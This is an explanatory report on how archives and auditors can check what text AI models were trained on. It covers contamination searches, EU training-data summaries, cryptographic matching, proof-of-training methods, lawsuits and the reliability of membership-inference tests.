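Reworded questions are the largest gap in these searches. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for them in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pre-training text. They converted each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and had a language model judge samples of the closest matches. A match counted if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test question.

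They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the CodeForces competition problems. A 13-gram search would have caught 0.1% of the MBPP matches and 6.1% of the CodeForces ones. All the standard methods combined caught 0.6% and 10.9%.

These figures probably make n-gram search look worse than it is. Olmo 3's developers had already removed text that shared n-grams with benchmarks, so many of the easy matches were gone. The definition is also broad. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a task so common that another version of it may have nothing to do with the benchmark.

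The missed matches can still raise benchmark scores. Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at about the rate they had estimated for Olmo 3's data. The models' scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

A more flexible search can find some near-copies. Yoneda and colleagues built a tool that also accepts words with similar meanings, and small insertions and deletions. They tried it on 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. Exact search flagged 338, and the flexible search added 36, of which they judged 29 to be real after checking by hand. Eighteen of those had slight changes, such as an extra comma. The other 11 were the same problem with different numbers, which an auditor may or may not count as a leak. The tool compares single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and it would usually miss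 a full paraphrase too.

A translated question shares almost no n-grams with the original. This is a particular problem for a Danish or Norwegian archive, since most well-known benchmarks are in English. The auditor could translate the questions first, but two translators rarely choose the same 13 words in a row. Searching for the names and numbers in a question may work better, but it returns many more false hits.

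The search also can't find words inside an image. Scanned exam papers and photographed worksheets have no searchable text until someone runs text recognition on them, and web pages often show formulas as pictures. Questions that refer to images can also cause false hits, since "What is the area of the shaded region?" may appear word for word on a page with a different diagram.

### What it would cost to search a deposit archive

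Xu and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl is about a petabyte and that indexing all of it would take one of their machines 1,200 days, or about 1.2 days per terabyte of text. The index would take up 440 terabytes, 0.44 times the size of the text. Yoneda and colleagues ran the same software on a different machine and indexed about 1.3 terabytes in 22 hours, which is somewhat faster, but their attempt at the full 6.7 terabytes timed out.

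A deposit archive of a petabyte contains far less than a petabyte of text. If half of the UK Web Archive's estimated 18 billion files are pages or documents with an average of 4,000 bytes of text, the text comes to

9 × 10⁹ × 4,000 bytes = 36 terabytes

Both assumptions are guesses. If every file had 10,000 bytes of text, which is surely too high, the total would be 180 terabytes.

| | 36 TB of text | 180 TB of text | 1 PB of text |
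| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the FM-index | 16 TB | 79 TB | 440 TB |
| Time on one machine | 43 days | 216 days | 1,200 days |
| Cost at an assumed $13 an hour | $13,000 | $67,000 | $374,000 |

These times don't include extracting the text from the WARC files. Reading the UK Web Archive's 2.25 petabytes at one gigabyte a second would take 26 days, though a library could read from many disks at once. Yearly crawls collect many unchanged pages again, so the library could also save work by indexing each distinct text once, with a list of its capture times.

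For a single audit, the library may not need to index the archive. It can index the questions instead, as *K2-Horizon* and *MixtureVitae* do with benchmarks. Ten thousand 60-word questions have 480,000 13-grams, which fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory. A program then reads through the archive's text once and notes every match. The library has to repeat the pass for each new list of questions, so an index of the archive is worth building only if auditors come back often. Even with that index, looking up 480,000 13-grams one at a time would take more than five days at about a second per lookup.

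Searching by meaning takes much more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end graphics processors to convert 260 gigabytes of text into vectors. At that rate, 36 terabytes would take about nine months.

### What a hit proves

A full match in an open-web capture from before the training cutoff proves that the question was public early enough for the developer to have collected it. If the page also has the answer, the developer could have collected both. A failed search doesn't prove that the question wasn't public, because the archive may not have captured the page and the search may have missed a reworded copy.

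*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, uses the web as a stand-in for training data, on the stated assumption that a question found online is probably in the training data of at least one model. Finding a question online is a sensible reason to replace it, but not enough to accuse a particular developer of training on it, because that developer may never have collected the page.

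A developer may also have searched for the question and removed it. *K2-Horizon* scans its training data for benchmark questions and deletes matching documents. But such filters can miss even exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's post-training datasets. The Olmo team had reported a score on ZebraLogic, and has since fixed the error.

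## Comparing a developer's training records with an archive

An archive search finds text that a developer could have collected. If the developer has also published an account of its training corpus, an auditor can compare the two. EU law now requires such accounts for general-purpose models, but those from the biggest developers are too vague to allow much comparison.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who releases a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even for free, to publish a summary of the content used to train it. This rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The summary has to cover every stage of training, but not the web pages that a chatbot fetches while answering.

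Developers fill in a template from the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The most useful entries for an auditor are:

- the amount of text, in one of three ranges (under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more)
- the latest date on which the developer obtained training data
- the name of every large public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind
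- the names of the developer's crawlers and the period in which they collected data
- the top 10% of the web domains that the developer crawled, ranked by amount of content (for small companies, the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer)

The upper limit of the middle range for text is 10,000 times the lower limit. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed exact figures, criticises these broad ranges in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

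A full domain list would be much more informative. Suppose site sizes follow a common pattern in which the hundredth-largest site has a hundredth as much text as the largest. The top k of N domains then hold roughly

(ln k + 0.58) / (ln N + 0.58)

of the text. For a developer that crawled 10 million domains, the top 10% would account for about 86%. A small company's 1,000 domains would account for about 45%.

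The template asks for the "top and second-level domain", such as example.com. Read literally, this would reduce bbc.co.uk and millions of other British sites to co.uk. A developer acting in good faith would presumably give the full name.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order changes, have a model withdrawn and impose fines, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A developer whose summary is missing or inadequate can be fined 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models began with 36 staff.

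The Commission's AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training corpus, so a novelist or an exam board can't find that out from the regulator. The Commission only recommends that developers tell copyright owners, on request, whether they used content from a domain not on the list.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the Commission was also asking about copyright (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). No provider appears to have been fined over a summary by early December.

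### What developers have published

The leading developers ignored the rule for months. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025), Open Future complained that OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series had all been released without a meaningful summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five.

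Many more appeared around the start of enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 by 7 August and 80 by early December. There is no official register, as Maynard points out, so others may exist.

The lab grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find and act on it). These are some of the 64 results in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

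| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to small developers, many of them with open models. The lab also found no summary for 46 models that it thinks need one, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6.

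OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what an auditor typically gets. It puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens and names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without specifying which releases. That omission matters for benchmark contamination because the share of GSM8K questions that Xu and colleagues found in Common Crawl varied widely between monthly releases.

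In its template, the Commission asks for domain names, but OpenAI gives types of site, such as "legal and government resources". The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found in August that no developer had named the sites it crawled. This is partly because the Commission asks for a list in the template, perhaps as a downloadable file, but refers to a "summarised narrative form" in the notice before it. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this entry soon after the template came out.

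The dates in OpenAI's summary are more useful. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the training cutoff for GPT-6 Astra, but according to the summary, crawling continued until about May and some data arrived as late as 6 August. This may explain why *FinCutBench* measured knowledge up to June. The August data could be contractor-written exercises with no recent news, but an auditor choosing texts that the model can't have seen should still ignore the April date.

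OpenAI gives the start of the crawling period as about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Either the period includes pages that somebody else collected, or it refers to something other than the crawler's visits.

### What an archive adds to a list of sites or pages

If a developer names the domains in its training data, an auditor can use an archive to sample what those sites contained. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* argued that listing domains would let outsiders examine the text themselves and that developers wouldn't have to predict what people might want to know.

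For example, a list might include an exam board's domain, from which the archive has 8,000 distinct pages captured before the cutoff. The auditor opens 200 at random and finds questions with answers on 30 of them, or 15%. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the archive has roughly 800 to 1,600 such pages. This estimates what the site offered but doesn't show how much of it the developer kept.

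An auditor also needs the name of the developer's crawler to tell whether an archived robots.txt file applied to the developer, because a site can use that file to bar one crawler and admit another. OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, but the AI Accountability Lab found that some companies, including Mistral, did not name theirs.

An auditor who has a list of page addresses and the times the developer fetched them could reconstruct many of the pages from the archive. Suppose the developer fetched a page on 14 May, and the archive has captures from 2 May and 1 June with the same fingerprint. The developer very probably received that version, unless the page changed and then changed back. If the fingerprints differ, the auditor has to read both captures. A benchmark question that appears in both was probably on the page on 14 May.

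Corpora built from Common Crawl often include each page's URL, but no leading commercial developer appears to publish the URLs for its whole corpus.

### Why exact fingerprints fail

A developer that won't publish its text or its list of pages might still share fingerprints of its documents. The library could then compare them with fingerprints of its own holdings, but ordinary fingerprints match only if the files are identical.

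The fingerprints in a capture index are normally computed from the whole file the server sent, including page code, menus and advertisements. A training corpus usually contains only the text left after cleaning. The developer's software may also have standardised the quotation marks, removed email addresses and split a long page in two. The same exam paper will therefore almost never have the same fingerprint in both places, so a failure to match does not show whether the developer has it.

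The library could run the developer's cleaning program on its own captures before calculating fingerprints. This helps if the developer shares the exact version, but a different date in a page's footer would still prevent a match.

Invisible characters can also prevent a match, because they give passages that look identical to a reader different fingerprints. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) hid marks made of such characters in ordinary text. The marks survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including those for the web corpora C4 and FineWeb.

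Approximate fingerprints cope much better with small changes. In a common method called MinHash, a program cuts each text into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then estimates the similarity

J = (number of distinct runs in both texts) / (number of distinct runs in either text)

To do this, the program turns every run into a number with a hash function and keeps only the smallest number for each text. Every run is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the chance that the two texts share it is J. The program repeats this with, for example, 128 different hash functions. The share of hash functions for which the two smallest numbers match is an estimate of J, usually correct to within a few percentage points.

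If two versions of a 60-word question differ by one word in the middle, each has 56 five-word runs, five of which contain that word. The versions share 51 of the 61 distinct runs, so J is 0.84 and about 107 of the 128 numbers should agree. Exact fingerprints would not reveal any connection between the two versions.

MinHash works badly when a short text sits inside a long one. If the same question appears on a 2,000-word page, J is below 3% even when every word of the question matches. The two sides should therefore compare passages of similar length. Developers commonly use MinHash to remove near-duplicates, so some may already have suitable numbers for whole documents, though not for passages.

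### Matching without showing the text

Anyone who receives ordinary fingerprints can test guesses at the text behind them. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection largely prevents this. In the version below, H(x) is the fingerprint of passage x, converted into a kind of number that is easy to raise to a power, though it is practically impossible to work out the power from the result.

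1. The library chooses a secret number a and sends the developer H(x)ᵃ for each passage it wants to check.
2. The developer raises each value to its own secret power b and returns H(x)ᵃᵇ.
3. The library reverses its own step, which leaves H(x)ᵇ.
4. The developer supplies H(y)ᵇ for every passage y in its corpus, and the library looks for its own values in that list.

If x and y are the same passage, the values match. The developer can't test guesses about the library's passages because it doesn't know a. The library can test a new passage only by sending it through the developer, which can limit the number of requests.

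The computation would be large but affordable for a big company. Ten trillion tokens contain about 10¹³ overlapping runs. If one processor core calculates 20,000 powers a second, 1,000 cores would need about six days. At 32 bytes per value, the list would take 320 terabytes, but the developer could reuse it for later audits.

This protocol finds only exact matches, so the developer and the library still have to clean and divide their text in the same way. As with ordinary fingerprints, it is unclear whether UK deposit law would let a library take part. A dishonest developer could also run the protocol on an edited copy of its corpus.

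### Checking whether the records are true

An auditor can use an archive to find invented entries in a developer's records. Suppose the auditor picks 300 entries at random from those with a capture close to the stated date, and all of them match the archive. If 1% of such entries were false in a way the archive could reveal, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of these entries are false in that way.

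A developer with something to hide is more likely to leave pages out of its training records than to invent them, and an archive can't show which pages were left out. To detect omissions, the auditor needs evidence that links the records to the model.

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to verify which data a model was trained on, which they call "Proof-of-Training-Data". The developer gives a verifier the training data in the order it was used, the training settings, and copies of the model saved at intervals. The verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks that the resulting parameters are close to the saved ones.

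The method also requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed, the starting number for the random choices made in training, so that it can't search afterwards for choices that fit a false history. Because a model temporarily fits recent training data too closely, the verifier also checks the records against saved copies of the model. The first copy saved after the model is recorded as processing a document should predict that document unusually well.

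In experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on an earlier scheme called proof of learning. They are better at catching large deceptions than small ones. If false data affects 5% of 1,000 intervals, repeating 60 intervals at random has a 95% chance of including at least one affected interval. If the developer hides a single exam question that it used once, the chance is 6%. Even if the repeated intervals include that one, the check could miss the question, because one question may change the parameters less than the rounding differences between two kinds of processor.

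*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) later addressed the rounding problem by having the trainer record certain rounding decisions. An auditor with different hardware can then reproduce the run exactly, but still needs the training data to do so.

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that need, because they let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. They are still far too slow for large models. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters and train for many thousands of steps.

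A deposit library could help by storing a dated commitment to the developer's training records. Before training, the developer would fingerprint every document, pair the fingerprints, fingerprint each pair, and repeat until only one fingerprint was left. It would deposit that final fingerprint with the library, and if the records were later changed, they would no longer match it. To prove that a document was in a list of 10 billion, the developer would need to reveal only 34 other fingerprints. If the list was sorted, the developer could also prove that a document was absent by showing the two neighbouring entries it would have fallen between. The commitment would show whether the list had changed since it was deposited, but the list could have been incomplete from the start.

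Publishers could also hide marks in their texts in advance, so that an auditor can later test whether a model was trained on them. The marks that Li and colleagues tested have two parts. The auditor gives the model the first part and checks whether it produces the second. The test detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives when 40 marked documents made up 4% of the training set. An archived copy with the mark intact would prove that the publisher hadn't added it after seeing the model's answers. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, a later round of training on a small set of texts, so the marks may be much harder to detect in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

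### What lawsuits have revealed

Lawsuits have revealed more about the books in commercial corpora than the EU summaries have. The best-documented case is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, brought by three authors. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. About 196,000 came from a collection called Books3, at least five million from Library Genesis and at least two million from Pirate Library Mirror.

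Anthropic had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. The training notice on Anthropic's website mentions "physical texts" as a possible source but doesn't give these details.

Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use under US law, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. He also found that Anthropic had kept pirated copies after deciding not to train on them. A list of the files a company downloaded may therefore include works it never trained on. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

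Internal documents in *Kadrey v. Meta* showed that Meta had downloaded books from Library Genesis. Meta named Books3 in its 2023 paper on the first LLaMA model, but it said much less about its data for later models. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that people commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as a reason for such secrecy.

Even a court can't always get a developer's training records. In a case brought by authors, OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. In *The New York Times*'s case, the newspapers' team spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided, and OpenAI engineers then accidentally erased some of the results.

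Deposit catalogues could help identify the works in a list of pirated files. In the Anthropic case, Judge Alsup left Books3 out of the class action partly because its files were harder to identify. US copyright records are not much help because, as Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation notes in Techdirt, the Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of copyrighted works.

A national library's catalogue gives the title, author, publisher and year of nearly every book published in the country, along with the ISBN if there is one. Books from before about 1970 usually have none. If a file in the developer's records has an ISBN, a program can look it up. If the file has only a garbled title, library staff could compare a few of its pages with the deposited e-book. The program would also have to group editions, because the hardback, paperback and e-book of one novel normally have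 different ISBNs.

A catalogue includes books left out of the Anthropic settlement, which covered only works registered in time with the US Copyright Office. A British novel that was never registered there earned its author nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded it, but an auditor could still identify it in the British Library's catalogue. The catalogue doesn't show who owns the copyright today.

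## Testing whether a model was trained on one document

If a developer publishes no usable training records, an auditor can still use membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether a text was in its training corpus (a member) or not (a non-member). A test gives each text a score, and the auditor flags the text if its score passes a threshold.

Researchers usually rate a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random document from the training data (a member) above a random document from outside it (a non-member). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For an accusation against a developer, the share of members the test identifies while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members matters more. A test can have a fairly good AUC and still identify very few members at that error rate.

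### The main scores

Most tests start from the model's token probabilities. The simplest score is the average token loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss may be a trace of training, or the text may just be predictable.

One correction is to divide the loss by z(x), the size of the text in bytes after the compression program zlib has shrunk it:

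zlib score(x) = loss(x) / z(x)

Repetitive text is easy to predict but also compresses well, so dividing the loss by the compressed size makes it look less like training data. Some versions use the total loss instead of the average, because otherwise a long text gets a low score just for being long.

Min-K% averages the loss over only the K% of tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, often with K = 20. The idea is that an unseen text will contain a few words with very low probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence has eight tokens with a probability of 0.5 and two with 0.01. Its average loss is 1.48 and its Min-20% score is 4.61. If training raises the two rare tokens to 0.05 and leaves the rest unchanged, the average loss falls by 0.32 and the Min-20% score by 1.61.

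*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (Ke, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the loss for the model's uncertainty. Its score is loss − λ × entropy, where entropy is the average loss expected under the model's own probabilities and λ is usually 0.5. A low loss is then stronger evidence that the model was trained on the text where its predictions of what would come next were uncertain.

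A reference model corrects for predictability more directly. This is a second model, as similar as possible to the first, that did not train on the text:

reference ratio(x) = reference model's loss on x − tested model's loss on x

The difference between the two models' losses is called a ratio because a difference between logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. Suppose the tested model has a loss of 1.0 on a famous speech and 3.0 on an obscure sermon. Loss alone suggests that the speech is more likely to have been in the training data. If a reference model's losses are 1.0 and 3.4, subtracting the tested model's losses gives 0 for the speech and 0.4 for the sermon, which suggests that the sermon is more likely.

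| Score | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Average loss, zlib score, Min-K% | The model's probability for every token of the text |
| Loss corrected for entropy | Its probabilities for every possible next token |
| Reference ratio | Token probabilities from the tested model and from a suitable reference model |
| Word sampling | Only the model's generated text, but hundreds of queries |
| Active reconstruction | A copy of the model's parameters and the computing power to train it further |

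Word sampling is meant for closed models. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) give the model the opening of a text, ask for the next word several times, and measure how close the answers are in meaning to the real word. They then add the real word to the opening and do the same for the next one. They also repeat the process with texts known to be outside the training data placed in front of the passage, since this disturbs the model's predictions differently if it was trained on the passage. With ten samples per word, a 32-word passage takes about 620 sampled words. UK deposit law rules this method out for a web page or e-book that survives only in the archive.

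In active reconstruction, the auditor trains a copy of the model further, rewarding it for completing the suspect texts correctly. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) expected texts from the model's original training data to become easier to reconstruct than other texts. On a test set designed to limit date differences between the two groups, the method achieved an AUC of 0.61, while the older scores were at or below 0.51.

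### Why early results misled

Many early studies used old texts as members and new texts as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after 2022. The training data of any model trained in between should include the first group and can't include the second. The best published test identified 43.2% of the members at a 5% false-positive rate.

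Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the groups apart without using any language model. A program that only looked for dates identified 52.3% of the members at the same false-positive rate, and a simple classifier based on which words occurred identified 94.7%. On all eight published test sets they examined, a method that didn't use the language model beat the best published test.

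High scores on such sets are therefore no evidence that a test can detect whether a model was trained on a text, because the test may only be detecting that the text is old.

Members and non-members can differ noticeably even when the non-members come from just after the cutoff. In one set, the members were papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post their work, and the non-members were arXiv papers from March 2023, the month after the last members. Das and colleagues guessed "member" for every paper that cited nothing from 2022 or later. That caught 10.6% of the members with no false positives, while the best published test caught 5.9% with a 1% false positive rate. Even when all the members came from February 2023, the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from a conference with a March deadline.

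Researchers still use date splits. Yi and Li report AUCs of up to 0.90 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but their members are events from 2015 and 2016 and their non-members are from 2025. Ke and colleagues also use date-split sets for their main results. In one experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a model on competition problems from 2021 to 2024 and used the 2025 problems as non-members.

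A deposit library could easily make the same mistake, because newly written books are convenient non-members. Suppose an auditor compares novels from 2019 with novels deposited this autumn. The new ones mention different politicians, prices and phones, and the model may predict them less accurately for that reason alone. The test would then flag most of the 2019 novels as training data, and it would probably also flag a private 2019 diary that the model could not have been trained on.

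Before testing the model, the auditor should check whether a word-based classifier can separate the suspect texts from the comparison texts. The classifier should be trained on, say, 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* requires comparisons to pass this check before an audit, using a threshold set in advance. When the study drew members and non-members from different corpora, the classifier's AUC was about 0.95, so the comparison failed. When both came from the same corpus, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

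An AUC near 0.5 is necessary but not quite sufficient. Das and colleagues point out that groups of texts can look alike on average but still differ in their most unusual texts, which decide results at a 1% false-positive rate.

### A training run with known members

The cleanest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers chose which texts the model was trained on. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After pre-training on 4 trillion tokens, this model was trained on 50 billion tokens in a "mid-training" stage. The data for this stage and the random seed that fixes its order are public, so the researchers could rerun it almost exactly.

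The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths, and were about equally hard for the model to predict before that stage of training. A coin flip decided which one replaced some of the original text in the training data. The rest of the data, its order and the random seed matched the Allen Institute for AI's original run. The model from that run therefore served as the counterfactual, since it was nearly identical but had not trained on the inserted documents.

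The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. For each document d, the researchers calculated how much better the new model predicted it than the counterfactual did:

gain(d) = counterfactual's loss on d − new model's loss on d

On average, the inserted document gained 0.0221 more than its partner, which means a single exposure raised the probability of a typical token by about 2.2%. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4% of the pairs, so training on it had a measurable effect.

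The trace is rarely enough to show that a model was trained on a particular document. The difference within a pair had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which was larger than the average effect. An auditor with one suspect document also doesn't have its twin for comparison. With the counterfactual as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767. It identified 3.8% of the members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate.

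No real auditor would have that reference model, so the researchers also tried weaker ones. The last column shows how many matched pairs are needed for an 80% chance of detecting training on the group as a whole, at the 5% significance level.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Matched pairs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (average loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |
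| The published model from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| A run on the original data in a different random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

The zlib score (0.517) and Min-K% (0.527), which don't use a reference model, did no better than the average loss. The reference model in the third row did nearly as well as the counterfactual, but it was trained on the exact original data. An auditor can't train such a reference for a commercial model, because the training data is secret.

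The figure of 13 pairs follows from the average effect and its spread. For this kind of test, the number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0309 / 0.0221)² ≈ 12.1

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard values for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Rounding up gives 13. The same weak signal that fails for one document works for a dozen, because the random differences average out. But this needs a matched non-member for every suspect text, so it doesn't mean that any 13 documents will do.

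### What can be mistaken for membership

Training on some arXiv papers also made the model better at predicting others. Held-out papers gained 0.0421 on average, and inserted papers gained a further 0.0232. Most of an inserted paper's gain therefore came from training on other papers, or possibly from small technical differences between the two runs. Banaei and colleagues also took 13 arXiv papers that neither run had trained on and compared them with Stack Exchange posts. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, and adding more papers would not have corrected the error.

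This spillover also explains much of the low 3.8%, because the arXiv papers' high scores determined the single threshold used for every kind of document. When the researchers gave each kind its own threshold, the test caught 16.5% of members overall, including 52% of the Stack Exchange posts but only 5.5% of the full arXiv papers. Dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its random error raised the overall figure to 31.4% with separate thresholds and to 8.8% with a single threshold. These later analyses were exploratory, and each separate threshold depends on only a few non-members.

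The Stack Exchange result is encouraging for anyone auditing exam questions, which are also short and formulaic, but it required a nearly perfect reference model. With the published earlier model as the reference, separate thresholds caught only 2.8% of members.

Differences in file format can also mislead a test. For 278 pairs, the researchers inserted text from a paper's source file but took its partner's text from a PDF. The counterfactual model had trained on neither, yet its losses separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers scored the inserted papers from their PDFs instead, only about 35% of the training effect was still visible. A library that tests a scan or PDF of a novel could therefore miss much of the evidence that a model was trained on the e-book.

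Testing more of a document improves detection only up to a point. For arXiv papers of at least 4,096 tokens, the AUC was 0.587 using the first 16 tokens and 0.726 using the first 4,096, and using the rest of the paper added almost nothing.

### Repetition, forgetting and post-training

Repeating a document in training makes it much easier to detect. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times and found that the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies.

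| Copies in the training data | Extra gain per token | Members caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0232 | 6% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 41% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 79% |

The percentages in the higher rows are rough because each row has about 100 pairs, so one or two non-members determine the threshold. Even so, a poem copied across many websites should be much easier to detect than a report that appeared once, unless the developer removed the duplicates.

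A document's effect on the model also fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the stage had an average effect of at least 0.084 soon after the model processed them, and at most 21% of that remained at the end. Documents inserted late had an initial effect of about 0.022, and up to 82% of that remained. Both groups ended with an effect of about 0.018. The early documents' larger initial effect and greater loss cancelled out because the learning rate, which controls how strongly each text changes the model, fell steadily to zero. Under a different schedule, early documents might be harder to detect than late ones.

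When the researchers put both models through the official post-training recipe, a surprisingly large 89% of the average effect survived. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose slightly to 4.7%. However, the effects before and after post-training were only weakly correlated across documents, so a text that stood out in the base model might not stand out in the finished chatbot.

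These results all come from one small model and one stage of training. Each inserted document began at the start of a training window, which may have made it easier to detect.

### Stronger tests and fairer comparisons

Using more reference models makes a test stronger, but not strong enough. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each text was in the training data of some reference models but not others. The researchers could therefore compare the tested model's loss on a text with the losses of both groups and judge which group it resembled.

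With 128 reference models per test and normal training, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every model size and was only 0.553 for the largest. Doubling the reference models to 256 barely changed it in a trial. Repetition helped here as well. Training one small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. The verdict on an individual text was often unstable and could change if the researchers trained the tested model with a different random seed.

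Hayes and colleagues also found that a model may rarely recite texts it was trained on. Of the 1,000 texts that the test rated most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were. Yet getting the model to continue even the easiest of those 713 word for word would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An auditor shouldn't conclude from a model's failure to recite a text that it never trained on that text.

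OLMo-Detect, a benchmark by Shi and colleagues, compares 18 tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members (documents in the training data) and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and text quality. A word-based classifier could not tell the two groups apart. The zlib score and a newer method that learns from labelled examples tied for the best AUC, at 0.68. The tests that do not use labelled examples averaged 0.58.

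Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. Individual AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, in directions that were hard to predict. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised perplexity's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib score's AUC by 0.31. A poorly matched comparison set can therefore hide real membership or suggest membership where there is none.

The zlib score did better here than in the OLMo 2 re-run, where its AUC was 0.517. One likely reason is that Banaei and colleagues also matched their pairs on difficulty, which removes the differences that scores like this mainly measure. Some OLMo-Detect members also occurred several times in the training data.

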